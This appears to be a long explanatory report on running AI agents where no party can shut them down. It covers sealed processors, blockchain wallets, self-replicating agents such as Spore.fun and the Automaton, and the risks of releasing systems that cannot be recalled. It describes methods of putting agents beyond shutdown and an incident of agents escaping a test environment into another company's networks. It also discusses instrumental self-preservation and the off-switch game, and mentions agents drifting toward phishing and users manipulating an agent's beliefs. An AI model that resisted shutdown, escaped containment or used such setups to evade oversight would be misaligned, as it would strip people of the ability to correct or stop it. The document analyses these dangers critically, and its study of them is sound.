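# Releasing powerful AI onto networks that no one can control or shut down: the dangers, the safeguards and the pressure to skip them

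## What does it mean for a network to be beyond anyone's control?

A computer network is beyond anyone's control when no single person, company or government can halt it. The internet is the familiar example. Since at least 2024, developers have also put AI systems on newer networks designed to have this property, where a program keeps running even if the person who launched it wants it to stop. If an AI system on such a network turns out to have a dangerous fault, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can withdraw an ordinary AI product. Meanwhile, AI systems have become able to do much more than answer questions.

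A model is a trained AI program. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private and only lets customers send requests to the model. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, use websites and carry out many steps without a person directing each one.

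Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and affect. One method is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can act and fail without affecting anything outside. A developer who is satisfied with the tests may then release the model all at once or by staged deployment, widening access step by step with a check before each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that staged deployment can reveal faults among a small group of users before everyone has the model. Recall means withdrawing, correcting or switching off a system after release. Staged deployment relies on recall, because finding a fault is of little use if the developer can no longer recall the system.

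### Where it runs, what it reaches, who can stop it

"Pulling the plug" on an AI system raises three questions, though people who talk of it usually have only one in mind. The questions are where the weights run, what the system can reach, and who can switch it off.

A model's weights run on particular machines in particular buildings. An agent that logs in to a server in another country still runs on its original machine. Its reach determines how much damage it can do while it runs, and even a model in one locked room may be connected to much of the world. Switching it off depends on who has the technical and legal power to do so. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) ask "who can decisively intervene". For conventional computing, they answer that a cloud provider can shut down the machine it rents out, a platform can suspend an account, and a regulator can compel a company to change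 or close a service.

Whether anyone can shut a system down is a separate question from how clever or independent it is. Hu and Rong distinguish autonomy, which is acting without continuous human direction, from "sovereignty", which means only that no outside party can end the system unilaterally. An agent on a company's cloud may work alone for days and still stop as soon as the company ends the process, while a simple program that follows rigid rules may run where nobody can end it.

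### Why nobody controls the internet

An AI agent reaches other systems mostly through the internet. Every cable, router and server in it has an owner, but Carpenter (1996), in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, considered it fortunate that nobody owns the whole and that "nobody can turn it off".

The internet is beyond anyone's control because of its design. The network only carries packets of data, and the machines at its ends do everything else. Carpenter stresses that this "end-to-end" principle helps communication survive failures: if the record of a conversation exists only at its two endpoints, a machine between them can fail without destroying anything essential, and the traffic takes another path. Telecommunications companies own the cables and answer to national law, as Hu and Rong observe, but no single failure would disable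 global connectivity, and the volume and encryption of the traffic keep the carriers from judging what they carry. According to *critical properties of the internet way of networking*, a newcomer needs no permission to connect, and no international policy fixes who may join or what they should pay.

Each owner has full power over its own machines and almost none over the others, so controlling the whole network would require someone who could command all the owners. A government can give orders to the carriers in its own territory, but not to those across the border.

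A program does not become as durable as the internet just by running on it. The internet's system for carrying messages has no off switch, but a website on one server disappears when the owner turns that server off. Likewise, an agent in one company's data centre can use the internet to reach distant computers, but this does not protect it from being shut down.

### Four cases, from the easiest to stop to the hardest

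The easiest system to stop is a model in a working sandbox. The model runs on the developer's machines and can reach nothing else, so the developer can end it by stopping the process. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call termination trivial for any agent that depends on a human sponsor for its machines and accounts, because the sponsor need only shut down the process or revoke the credentials. A sandbox also gives the developer more time to act. If nothing the model does has effects outside, a developer who notices trouble a week late has lost little more than a week of computing. These advantages last only while the sandbox works, and sandboxes do fail.

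When containment fails, or when a developer opens the connection on purpose, a model can reach the internet while its weights stay on the developer's machines. This happened in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into another AI company's networks. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the weights never left OpenAI's hardware, so someone could have cut the power to the machines as a last resort. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that strong AI systems run across many computers, with no single power switch. Both accounts can be true, because one company can own all those computers and shut them down without anyone else's agreement. But it may not be able to act fast enough, or may not know that anything needs stopping. This is presumably why OpenAI told Axios that it is working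 towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Owning the machines that run a model gives only limited control over it. Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done on other people's computers, and the owner can stop it only while its weights stay on the owner's machines. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not copy their weights or try to obtain other machines to run on. Had they succeeded in doing both, they could have kept running even if OpenAI had switched off every machine it owned.

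According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, revoke access or shut it down entirely. A developer who has published a model's weights can do none of these things to a copy on somebody else's disk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Sites that distribute models can take the file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also release a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is hard even to find out where the copies are and what people do with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global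 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation among its priorities.

Open-weight models are uncontrollable in the sense that nobody can withdraw them once they are released, but a particular agent running on one can often be stopped. Each holder can delete only their own copy, so the model remains available. But a copy does nothing unless it is running on a machine, and the person using that machine, or the cloud company that rents it out, can usually shut the copy down.

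Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access that runs from wholly private models, through chat applications and paid connections for other companies' software, to downloadable weights and finally to published code and data as well. A developer can reverse the early steps, but not the release of weights once others have downloaded them. Theft of the weights would be just as irreversible, without the developer having chosen to release them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The same report found that the models anyone can already download were less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks.

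An agent is hardest to stop when it runs on infrastructure built so that no single party can stop it. Such an agent runs inside sealed sections of processors rented from many independent owners, and keeps its money on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no one participant can rewrite. Hu and Rong consider each party that might be asked to intervene. The processor's owner cannot see what runs in the sealed section, and the manufacturer designed the seal to keep everyone out, itself included. The participants who maintain the blockchain would have to break its rules to single out one program, and the person who launched the agent may never have held its keys. Suppliers cannot easily refuse to serve the agent either. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes computing power that anyone, even a program, can buy without an account or any company's consent. Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural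 hardness" for the degree to which the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse. This arrangement would give the agent a great deal of it, while a company's cloud would give the same agent very little.

Qu and colleagues reach a similar result for a self-sovereign agent, which pays for its own operation and can move or copy itself. Such an agent can run on ordinary rented servers. If it runs on only one host, that host can shut it down, however much money it has. Once it can start copies elsewhere, the group of copies persists as long as new ones appear faster than people take them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown, in the paper's notation). Each host can then shut down only the copy on its own machines. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues did not think anyone had built a complete agent of this kind. They judged the existing attempts fragile because most relied on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies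 for income.

An agent on such a network is "beyond anyone's control" in the sense that no single party can stop it. Whether many parties could act together in time is a separate question. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes responsibility as spread over model providers, chip manufacturers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop the agent. That may be true of each of them alone, but it does not follow that they could not stop it together. Hu and Rong define sovereignty as the absence of *unilateral* power to override, and they allow that coordinated action might achieve what individual action cannot. They also write of "non-terminable" agents, which claims more than their definition supports. The owner of a machine can always cut its power, but cannot tell which sealed job is the one to stop or prevent a stranger's machine from taking it up.

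An agent that nobody can switch off is not necessarily misbehaving. Hyperdimensional distinguishes "rogue" agents from "self-sovereign" ones. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were rogue, but their owner could still stop them, whereas a self-sovereign agent might do lawful paid work indefinitely. The danger comes when an agent is both, or when a self-sovereign agent later turns out to be rogue.

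### Release as an experiment

An experimental network is an open system whose operators have given up, or never had, the power to halt it. The internet's operators never had that power. Someone who puts a smart contract (a program that a blockchain stores and runs) on a blockchain gives it up at launch, unless the code includes a way to halt the program. The word "experimental" is a little misleading, because scientists can normally end their experiments.

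Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release self-sovereign agents in this spirit, with independent funds and minimal outside control, and they draw a comparison with the early days of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project. The comparison seems fair for motives but is weaker for risks, because Bitcoin's software follows fixed rules until people agree to change them, whereas the fullest version of the agent they describe rewrites its own strategies and code as it runs. The Hyperdimensional essay claims that its author has met people, some of them well resourced, who intend to release swarms of such agents as performance art or from a conviction that mere computation can never be unsafe. It does not name them, so it is hard to judge how serious they are.

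A complete ban on releasing capable systems that nobody can recall is hard to defend, because developers already do something close to this whenever they publish open weights, and the benefits are real. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who could not afford to train a leading model, speakers of minority languages who can adapt one, and users who can keep sensitive data on their own devices. They accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as "capable" and what to compare a new release with. One approach is to estimate marginal risk, the amount by which a release increases the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can add up to a large one.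 If nobody can recall any of those releases, there is no obvious way to bring the total risk back down.

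## How can an AI agent be run so that no one can switch it off, and why would anyone want that?

The owner of an ordinary AI agent can switch it off at any time by ending the program, and the company that supplies its model can do so by banning the account. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes this as normal for agents that run in a company's cloud. Developers who want an agent that no one can switch off try to replace the owner's bank account, passwords and rented server with systems that no single person controls.

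### The building blocks

A public blockchain such as Ethereum is a record of transactions kept by thousands of computers. Each computer checks every new entry against the same rules, so nobody can add a false one. The record can also hold smart contracts, programs that can own money and pay it out on conditions written into their code. Hu and Rong explain in *Sovereign Agents* that even if a contract's code includes no way to halt it, a supermajority of the computers' operators could agree to change or end it. But an operator who acts alone in refusing to process the contract's transactions faces a financial penalty.

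A wallet lets an agent hold money on a blockchain. It consists of a public key, which works as an address for payments, and a private key, which authorises spending. Anyone can generate such a pair without registering anywhere. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives this as a reason for agents to use blockchains, since banks ask customers for government identification, which a program cannot get. Qu and colleagues add that the network has no way to disable a wallet.

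Whoever has the private key to a wallet controls the money in it, so an agent controls its own wallet only if nobody else has a copy of the key. This is hard to ensure on an ordinary server, where the administrator can read what is stored. Putting the key on a blockchain would be worse, because blockchains do not keep their contents confidential by default (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

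Developers therefore put the key in a sealed section of a processor, known as a trusted execution environment. Intel, ARM and AMD have developed versions, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend the idea to the processors that run AI models. The agent creates its key inside the sealed section, so no copy exists anywhere else. Outsiders can check what is running there through remote attestation, in which the sealed section produces a cryptographic proof that includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's code. Anyone who has the published code can compute its hash and compare the two. If someone had added a back door, the hashes would differ.

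Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program behaves well, so an exact copy of a badly designed agent passes the check.

Somebody can still unplug the machine that contains the sealed section. Decentralised compute networks are meant to solve this problem. In networks such as io.net, Render and Phala, smart contracts match jobs to independently owned machines and pay the owners in cryptocurrency. If one machine disappears, an agent with money can rent another. Phala's network also offers sealed processors, so an agent can get both sealed processing and replacement machines from one supplier. Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted such networks, and they call for more rigorous cost comparisons with ordinary cloud computing.

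### From launch to independence

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed a group of agents built from these parts in Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, traced the agents' blockchain transactions, and interviewed two of the core developers.

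A Spore.fun agent starts as a program with a memory, some planning ability and a file of behavioural settings, which the project calls a genome. It runs in a sealed section of a processor on Phala's network, where it creates its own login for the social network X. It then issues a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble, and advertises it on X. If traders buy the coin, the agent has money to rent the machine it runs on. When the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent copies its genome with random changes and launches one or more child agents. An agent that misses the target within a set time, such as 14 days, shuts itself down and sends its remaining money to a common fund.

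After the launch, the developers were supposed to watch without intervening. The project's creed was that "AI must be created only by AI". Hu and colleagues interviewed a developer who described the same separation in another agent, which registers its own accounts and posts without help, and whose maker cannot access its email or Twitter login.

The agents reproduced as planned. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the following generations had six, four and one. But by 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet.

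The agents also depended on their developers more than their creed allowed. Automated traders called snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up the child agents' coins as soon as they appeared, which drove out ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice within a few months. Hu and Rong consider these changes crucial to later generations' survival and ask whether the agents were living in the wild or in a "heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium".

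Another agent, tee_hee_he, was independent only for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes how the passwords for its X account and Ethereum wallet stayed inside a sealed section of an Intel processor until a timed release. Until then, no developer could act as the agent.

### Who can still intervene?

Hu and Rong's idea of infrastructural hardness is a way to test the claim that such an agent "cannot be stopped". They divide the infrastructure into six layers: physical equipment, internet protocols, the blockchain, the compute network, the sealed processor and the agent itself. A layer is harder when more independent parties run it, the agent alone holds the important keys, and nobody can change the rules without wide agreement. An agent also needs things that do not fit neatly into the six layers, such as a model and a way to reach customers.

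| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and electricity | Telecommunications companies and machine owners | Cut off a whole line or machine |
| Internet routing | Network operators | Block one route, after which traffic can take another |
| Blockchain | Thousands of independent operators | Halt or change a contract if a supermajority agrees |
| Processors | Owners who rent them out | Withdraw a machine, after which the agent needs another |
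| Sealed section | Chip manufacturers | Nothing from a distance, if the seal works as designed |
| Updates to its code | Whoever holds the update key | Change or stop the agent |
| Model | An AI company, or a host running open weights | Refuse its requests |
| Social media account | The platform | Limit or suspend it |
| Stablecoins | The company that issues them | Freeze them |

Hu and Rong write that an agent gains protection from each layer but remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. The vulnerability matters more because the agent needs every layer at once, so a wallet that nobody can seize does not make up for a model that its supplier can withdraw.

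The model is often the easiest part of an agent to cut off. Every computer on a blockchain repeats every step of a program, which is impractical for a large language model, so the model has to run on other machines. Hu and colleagues interviewed a manager at a cryptocurrency finance company who said that, for this reason, the agent as a whole is not really decentralised. A blockchain game developer they interviewed thought that most of today's agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or their connection to a model.

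If an agent relies on a company's closed model, the company can disable the agent by refusing its requests. An agent that uses an open-weights model can switch to another host if one refuses, though it still needs at least one that is willing to sell. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* gives the example of Venice.ai, which already sells access to such models for cryptocurrency.

It is hard to cut an agent off from hardware and electricity if many unrelated owners are offering machines. Spore.fun's agents were easier to cut off, because the team that created them belonged to the organisation whose network hosted them. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong treat the project as close to maximally sovereign and write that even the original developers cannot terminate its agents. Yet their own earlier field study, *Spore in the Wild*, mentions a kill switch that let the developers end any agent at will.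 One developer also told Hu and colleagues that a kill switch made the server stop running an agent if the value of its coin fell for two weeks.

Hu and Rong co-wrote all three papers but do not explain the difference in any of them. The field study and the developer's account are better evidence than the later summary because they come from direct contact with the system, though the developers may have changed it since. Possibly, too, nobody could access the agents' private keys, which would have kept the agents' money safe but would not have kept the agents running.

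Control over updates is another, less visible weak point. A developer of sealed agents told Hu and colleagues that a key management system determines who may change the agent's code. Depending on the design, this can be one person, a group whose members must sign together, or the voters of a blockchain-based organisation. If updates depend on one person's key, that person in practice owns the agent, whatever hardware it runs on.

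Spore.fun's agents also depended on X to find buyers for their coins. At the time of the field study, X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. Its policy against inauthentic accounts, introduced in April 2025, let it suspend bots it considered manipulative. A suspension would not have stopped an agent's program, but it would have cut the agent off from most of its buyers.

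An agent's money is less secure than the wallet that holds it. Many agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that the issuers can freeze these coins. The paper adds that anyone can restart an agent that has no money, even years later, by adding funds. This is true of the part of the agent that runs on a blockchain, but the rest would need a host that still had the program and its memory.

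### Other live projects and the help they had

Truth Terminal debuted on 17 June 2024, six months before Spore.fun. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and artist, created the chatbot as performance art. It ran its own Twitter account and posted absurd and provocative messages. It asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin. A memecoin called GOAT followed, and its total value peaked at $1 billion in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* credits Truth Terminal with issuing the coin, but *Trustless Autonomy* and *Sovereign Agents* attribute it to supporters.

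If supporters launched the coin, the chatbot's fortune is better evidence of human enthusiasm than of its ability to support itself. Andreessen chose to give it money, fans created a currency in its honour, and speculators drove up the price. Twitter could have suspended its account at any time. Ayrey compared the chatbot to a teenage boy who blows up letterboxes when bored, and he was uneasy enough about its wealth and following to consider a charitable trust, whose trustees would hold its assets and guide its development.

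Freysa, another experiment, had much narrower independence. The agent guarded a prize fund, and people tried to persuade it to pay out. Hu and Rong report that no human could override its decision except by persuading it, but that it controlled only the prize. Its makers had written all the rules of the game.

On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen claimed on X that he had built the first AI able to pay its own costs, improve itself and produce copies without human help. He named it the Automaton and called his wider vision "Web 4.0", an internet in which AI agents do business on their own behalf. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that the program wakes at regular intervals, looks for tasks and checks its wallet balance, spending less when the balance is low and stopping when it reaches zero. It buys computing from the same project's Conway Cloud service, which accepts stablecoins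 and requires no account or identification.

Christopher thinks none of the parts is new and notes that nobody has verified whether Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents are already running and that they drain $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they compete to earn money. Those are Wen's claims, and spending credits quickly is not evidence that the agents earn enough to cover their expenses.

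The Automaton also depends on companies that could cut it off. According to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, Conway Cloud's models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. If either company refused to serve Conway, every agent there would lose that company's model at once. ChainCatcher also listed Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the agents might be able to use instead.

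Vendors now use "sovereign" even for projects with a lot of human support. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises Sovra, an AI cartoonist that "earns for its survival" and improves itself with the help of human and AI contributors.

### The case for AI without an owner

Hu and colleagues asked people in this field why they want such agents. They interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying them, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recordings of public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 conference about AI agents on Ethereum. They found the interviewees by writing to known developers and asking for referrals. This is a reasonable way to learn what motivates the builders, but it doesn't measure how often the benefits occur, and most of the interviewees worked for organisations with a stake in the technology.

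The main motive found in the interviews was distrust of people. A fund manager can steal from the fund, and the founder of a cryptocurrency can suddenly sell a large holding and ruin the other investors. One interviewee said that investors worry less about this when an agent holds the keys. A developer at a cloud provider argued that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody has hijacked it, and that only sealed hardware with attestation can provide this. These interviewees saw the lack of an owner as a safety feature, because there is nobody to bribe or coerce.

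They also valued openness and continuity. The creator of a blockchain social app pointed out that everyone can see an agent's votes and payments and compare them with the promises in its proposal. An agent can also keep carrying out a policy after the people who adopted it have moved on, and it can sign transactions at any hour without a person. David Dao, a co-founder of the DeepGov project, wants AI "politicians" to help distribute public funding. He argues that they are more transparent than human ones because anyone can read their settings and rerun their decisions.

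Resistance to censorship matters most when powerful people want to stop the work. EigenCloud's site lists an anonymous platform for whistleblowers that relies on an agent in a sealed processor. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes a hypothetical agent that would carry out a dead person's wishes and that no relative or court could overrule. Such an agent would presumably have burned Franz Kafka's manuscripts, as he wished. The paper notes that Kafka asked Max Brod to do this, and that *The Trial* exists because Brod refused.

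Income is a more ordinary motive. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes people who launch an agent to trade or sell services and then collect its profits. That explains why someone would want an agent that works without supervision, but not why they would want one that no one can switch off. An owner who collects the profits and holds the keys has good reason to want an off switch too.

The scientific motive predates the current agents. Researchers in artificial life try to create digital organisms that keep producing new forms, as evolution does. *Spore in the Wild* explains that earlier systems such as Tierra and Avida stalled after an initial burst of novelty, perhaps because they were closed worlds with little left to adapt to. A blockchain connected to real markets offers an environment that keeps changing. Atsushi Masumori, Norihiro Maruyama and Takashi Ikegami built a smart contract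 that could copy itself and ran it on an Ethereum test network in 2022. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), they say they aim to create an artificial agent that lives for itself, "not as a tool for humans".

Spore.fun produced some of the novelty that these researchers hoped for. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam's posts rejected a proposal for people to help design the agents' children, while Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different memories the agents had accumulated, not to conscious intention. They concede that the run was short and did not demonstrate open-ended evolution. The developers had to step in to keep the lineage going, so it is unclear whether removing their control would have improved the experiment.

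Wen presents his project partly as a safety measure. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest, he argues for building autonomous AI openly rather than in private, and he expects agents eventually to outnumber people as the cost of running models falls. Openness helps others study a system, but it does not require making the system impossible to stop, since researchers can publish an agent's code and still run it on a machine they control.

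Ben Goertzel, who founded the blockchain-based AI marketplace SingularityNET, has long made the broader political argument that general AI, meaning AI with abilities as wide as a person's, should develop on a decentralised network so that no company or government can monopolise it. This is an argument against a single owner, so it is compatible with a network whose members can vote to shut a system down.

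### Objections from the same community

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, answered Wen within days: "Bro, this is wrong." EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that his main concern was the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. People who regularly check an AI system's work can correct a mistaken aim early. An agent that earns its own money and acts for months without review may do a lot of the wrong thing before anyone notices, and a more capable agent could do more of it.

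Buterin also questioned how sovereign these agents are when so many rely on centralised model providers. He objected to using Ethereum for this purpose. "The point of ethereum is to set us free," he wrote, and by "us" he meant people. At the 2025 conference, he had similarly described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), Buterin, Sophia Dew and Binji Pande discuss "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

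The software developer Nader Dabit defended Wen's project, arguing, in Christopher's summary, that cryptocurrency has usually advanced because someone released something strange before others understood why it mattered. Christopher sympathises with both sides and would like to see more such experiments in controlled settings. That would address much of Buterin's worry, but an agent in a controlled setting has an off switch, so it would not be the kind of agent Wen announced.

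Language models are also a poor match for the technology that protects them. Tomasz Stanczak, the founder of the Ethereum software company Nethermind, said at the same conference that smart contracts follow their code strictly, while language models make things up and make surprising decisions. People accept that nobody can interfere with a smart contract because they can read its code beforehand and work out what it will do, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Hu and colleagues find it paradoxical that builders who remove the need to trust any human operator must then trust the model completely.

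Even if an agent's hardware is perfectly sealed against the machine's administrator, outsiders can influence the agent through the public messages it has to read. On Spore.fun, hostile users repeatedly posted the same claims to an agent until it believed them and came to treat a coin it did not own as its own. One interviewee compared giving such a system important powers to storing nuclear codes in a vulnerable database.

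Several of the builders want some way to restrain an agent. One suggested human "counsellors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, and another proposed a group that could freeze an agent by signing together. Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of these systems because it leaves humans in control. That is a strong objection to a switch held by one developer, who could be bribed or threatened like any other owner. It is weaker against a switch that needs the agreement of many independent people, because the interviewees mostly wanted protection from any one person's control. But such a group would be slower to act in an emergency, and its members could also agree to silence a whistleblower.

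## Why is it dangerous to release a capable system where it cannot be recalled?

Long before anyone built the networks described above, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines that people cannot interrupt. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought a machine could be dangerous simply by being faster than its owner, even if it was no cleverer. People correct their actions by watching the results, and if a machine works faster than they can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

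Wiener's factory has an off switch, but the owner doesn't know that he needs it. An agent on a network that nobody controls is a harder case, because its owner can't stop it even if he notices the trouble in time. There are at least five arguments that releasing a capable system this way is dangerous. People often treat them as one argument, but they rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

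### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The simplest argument assumes nothing about how AI systems work:

1. Some systems that look safe at release will turn out to be harmful.
2. If someone can switch off a harmful system, the harm stops soon after it starts.
3. If nobody can switch it off, the harm continues.
4. Therefore, the same system is a worse bet without a switch than with one.

A hypothetical example shows how much worse a release is when the system cannot be recalled. Suppose a system runs for 10 periods and has a 2% chance of being harmful. It produces 10 units of benefit per period if it is safe and 500 units of harm per period if it is not. The expected benefit is 98% of 100, or 98. If the owner can switch off a harmful system after one period, the expected harm is 2% of 500, or 10, so the system's expected value is 98 − 10 = 88. If nobody can switch it off, the expected harm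 is 2% of 5,000, or 100, and the expected value is 98 − 100 = −2. Being able to switch the system off therefore raises its expected value by 90 units.

The second premise is the weakest, because it assumes that people notice the harm promptly, that they are willing to use the switch, and that it works. If they take five periods to notice, the value drops from 88 to 48. If they notice at once but the switch works only half the time, it drops to 43. Such delays happen. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Owners may also be reluctant to act. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. A switch that nobody would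 use adds no value, so the gap between the two kinds of release may be much smaller than 90.

The 2% can also be challenged. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but there is no comparable record or model for AI. This is a good reason not to trust the −2. If the chance of harm were 1.9%, the system without a switch would be worth about 3, and nobody can measure such a risk to a tenth of a percentage point. But the switch is valuable even if the 2% is wrong, because in this example it is worth 4,500 times the chance of harm, which is positive unless that chance is zero.

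Environmental economists have studied similar decisions for half a century. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers wilderness that nobody can restore after developing it. Preserving the land keeps open the option of building on it later, which has extra value if people may learn more about what the land is worth. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when people are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and they have an opportunity to learn more.

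Waiting is less certain to provide useful information about AI than about land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built anything. But a developer learns little from an unused model about how it would behave among millions of strangers. The economics therefore favours releasing the system in a form that the developer can withdraw, which provides the information without the commitment. It does not clearly favour keeping the system locked away. In the invented example, an owner could keep the switch for one period and give it up if nothing went wrong. The expected value would still be 88, provided that a harmful system could always be recognised in the first period.

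The calculation leaves out any benefit of giving up the switch. Some people would trust an agent more if it had no owner to bribe or threaten. That trust may be worth something, but the safe system would have to yield about 19 a period instead of 10 to make up for the missing switch.

### Reasons to avoid being stopped

The argument about mistakes treats the system as passive: it does harm until someone stops it. Another argument is that a capable system may try to prevent people from stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, trace this to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, meaning one that serves some other goal. The argument goes roughly as follows:

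1. The system is pursuing a goal that takes many steps.
2. It cannot reach almost any such goal if someone switches it off, and access, money and extra copies of itself usually help.
3. It is capable enough to work this out and act on it.
4. Therefore, it will tend to protect its access and acquire money and copies, whatever its goal is.

The argument does not require the system to have a survival instinct. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources to do so. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a more familiar comparison, with corporations. Society wants them to provide useful things without doing harm, but it gives them a simpler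 instruction, to maximise profit within the law. Some then lobby to change the law, or pollute and pay the fine because polluting is still profitable.

An agent on a network without an off switch has no owner it would need to resist, so the concern is what else it would do. If it collects money, access and copies of itself, it becomes harder to stop, even for many parties acting together.

The argument is most vulnerable at the step from having a reason to acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before they trusted it with anything important. They also expect systems trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. One such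 system, built to race boats, kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the course. This is a reasonable account of how a company adopts a machine, but it relies on shutting down and redesigning the early failures, which is impossible after an irrevocable release.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presses a different objection. The paper questions the assumption that an agent is indifferent to whether it tries to interfere with its own shutdown button. An agent that cared about human preferences would probably not be indifferent to evading a person's request to shut down, because the request tells it what people want and suggests that carrying on could end badly. To predict resistance, one must therefore assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. That is a much stronger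 claim than saying that perfect alignment is difficult. (Alignment means making a system's aims match those of the people it serves.)

This objection seems right about agents that care moderately about what people want, and it makes the argument from instrumental goals less general than its defenders often suggest. It is less reassuring about agents that must earn money to keep running. Such an agent need not start out hostile to human wishes to become harmful. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent launched for a harmless purpose could discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, and move towards it through small adjustments.

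An irrevocable release outlasts the conditions in which someone judged it harmless, and other people can later connect the same model to better tools. Within months of ChatGPT's appearance, Bengio himself wrote that language models had "little or no agency", but he added that people could turn them into goal-driven systems and that a program called Auto-GPT had already shown how. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's systems. A more common reply, that present systems are too weak for any of this to matter, may still be true of a particular weak model, and losing the power to recall such a model does little harm while it remains weak.

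### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues questioned the claim that capable systems will resist being switched off. They used a game between a human and a robot to study whether a designer could give a system a reason to leave the switch alone.

The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount, U, to the human. It aims to maximise U but doesn't know its value. The robot moves first and can bypass the human and act, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

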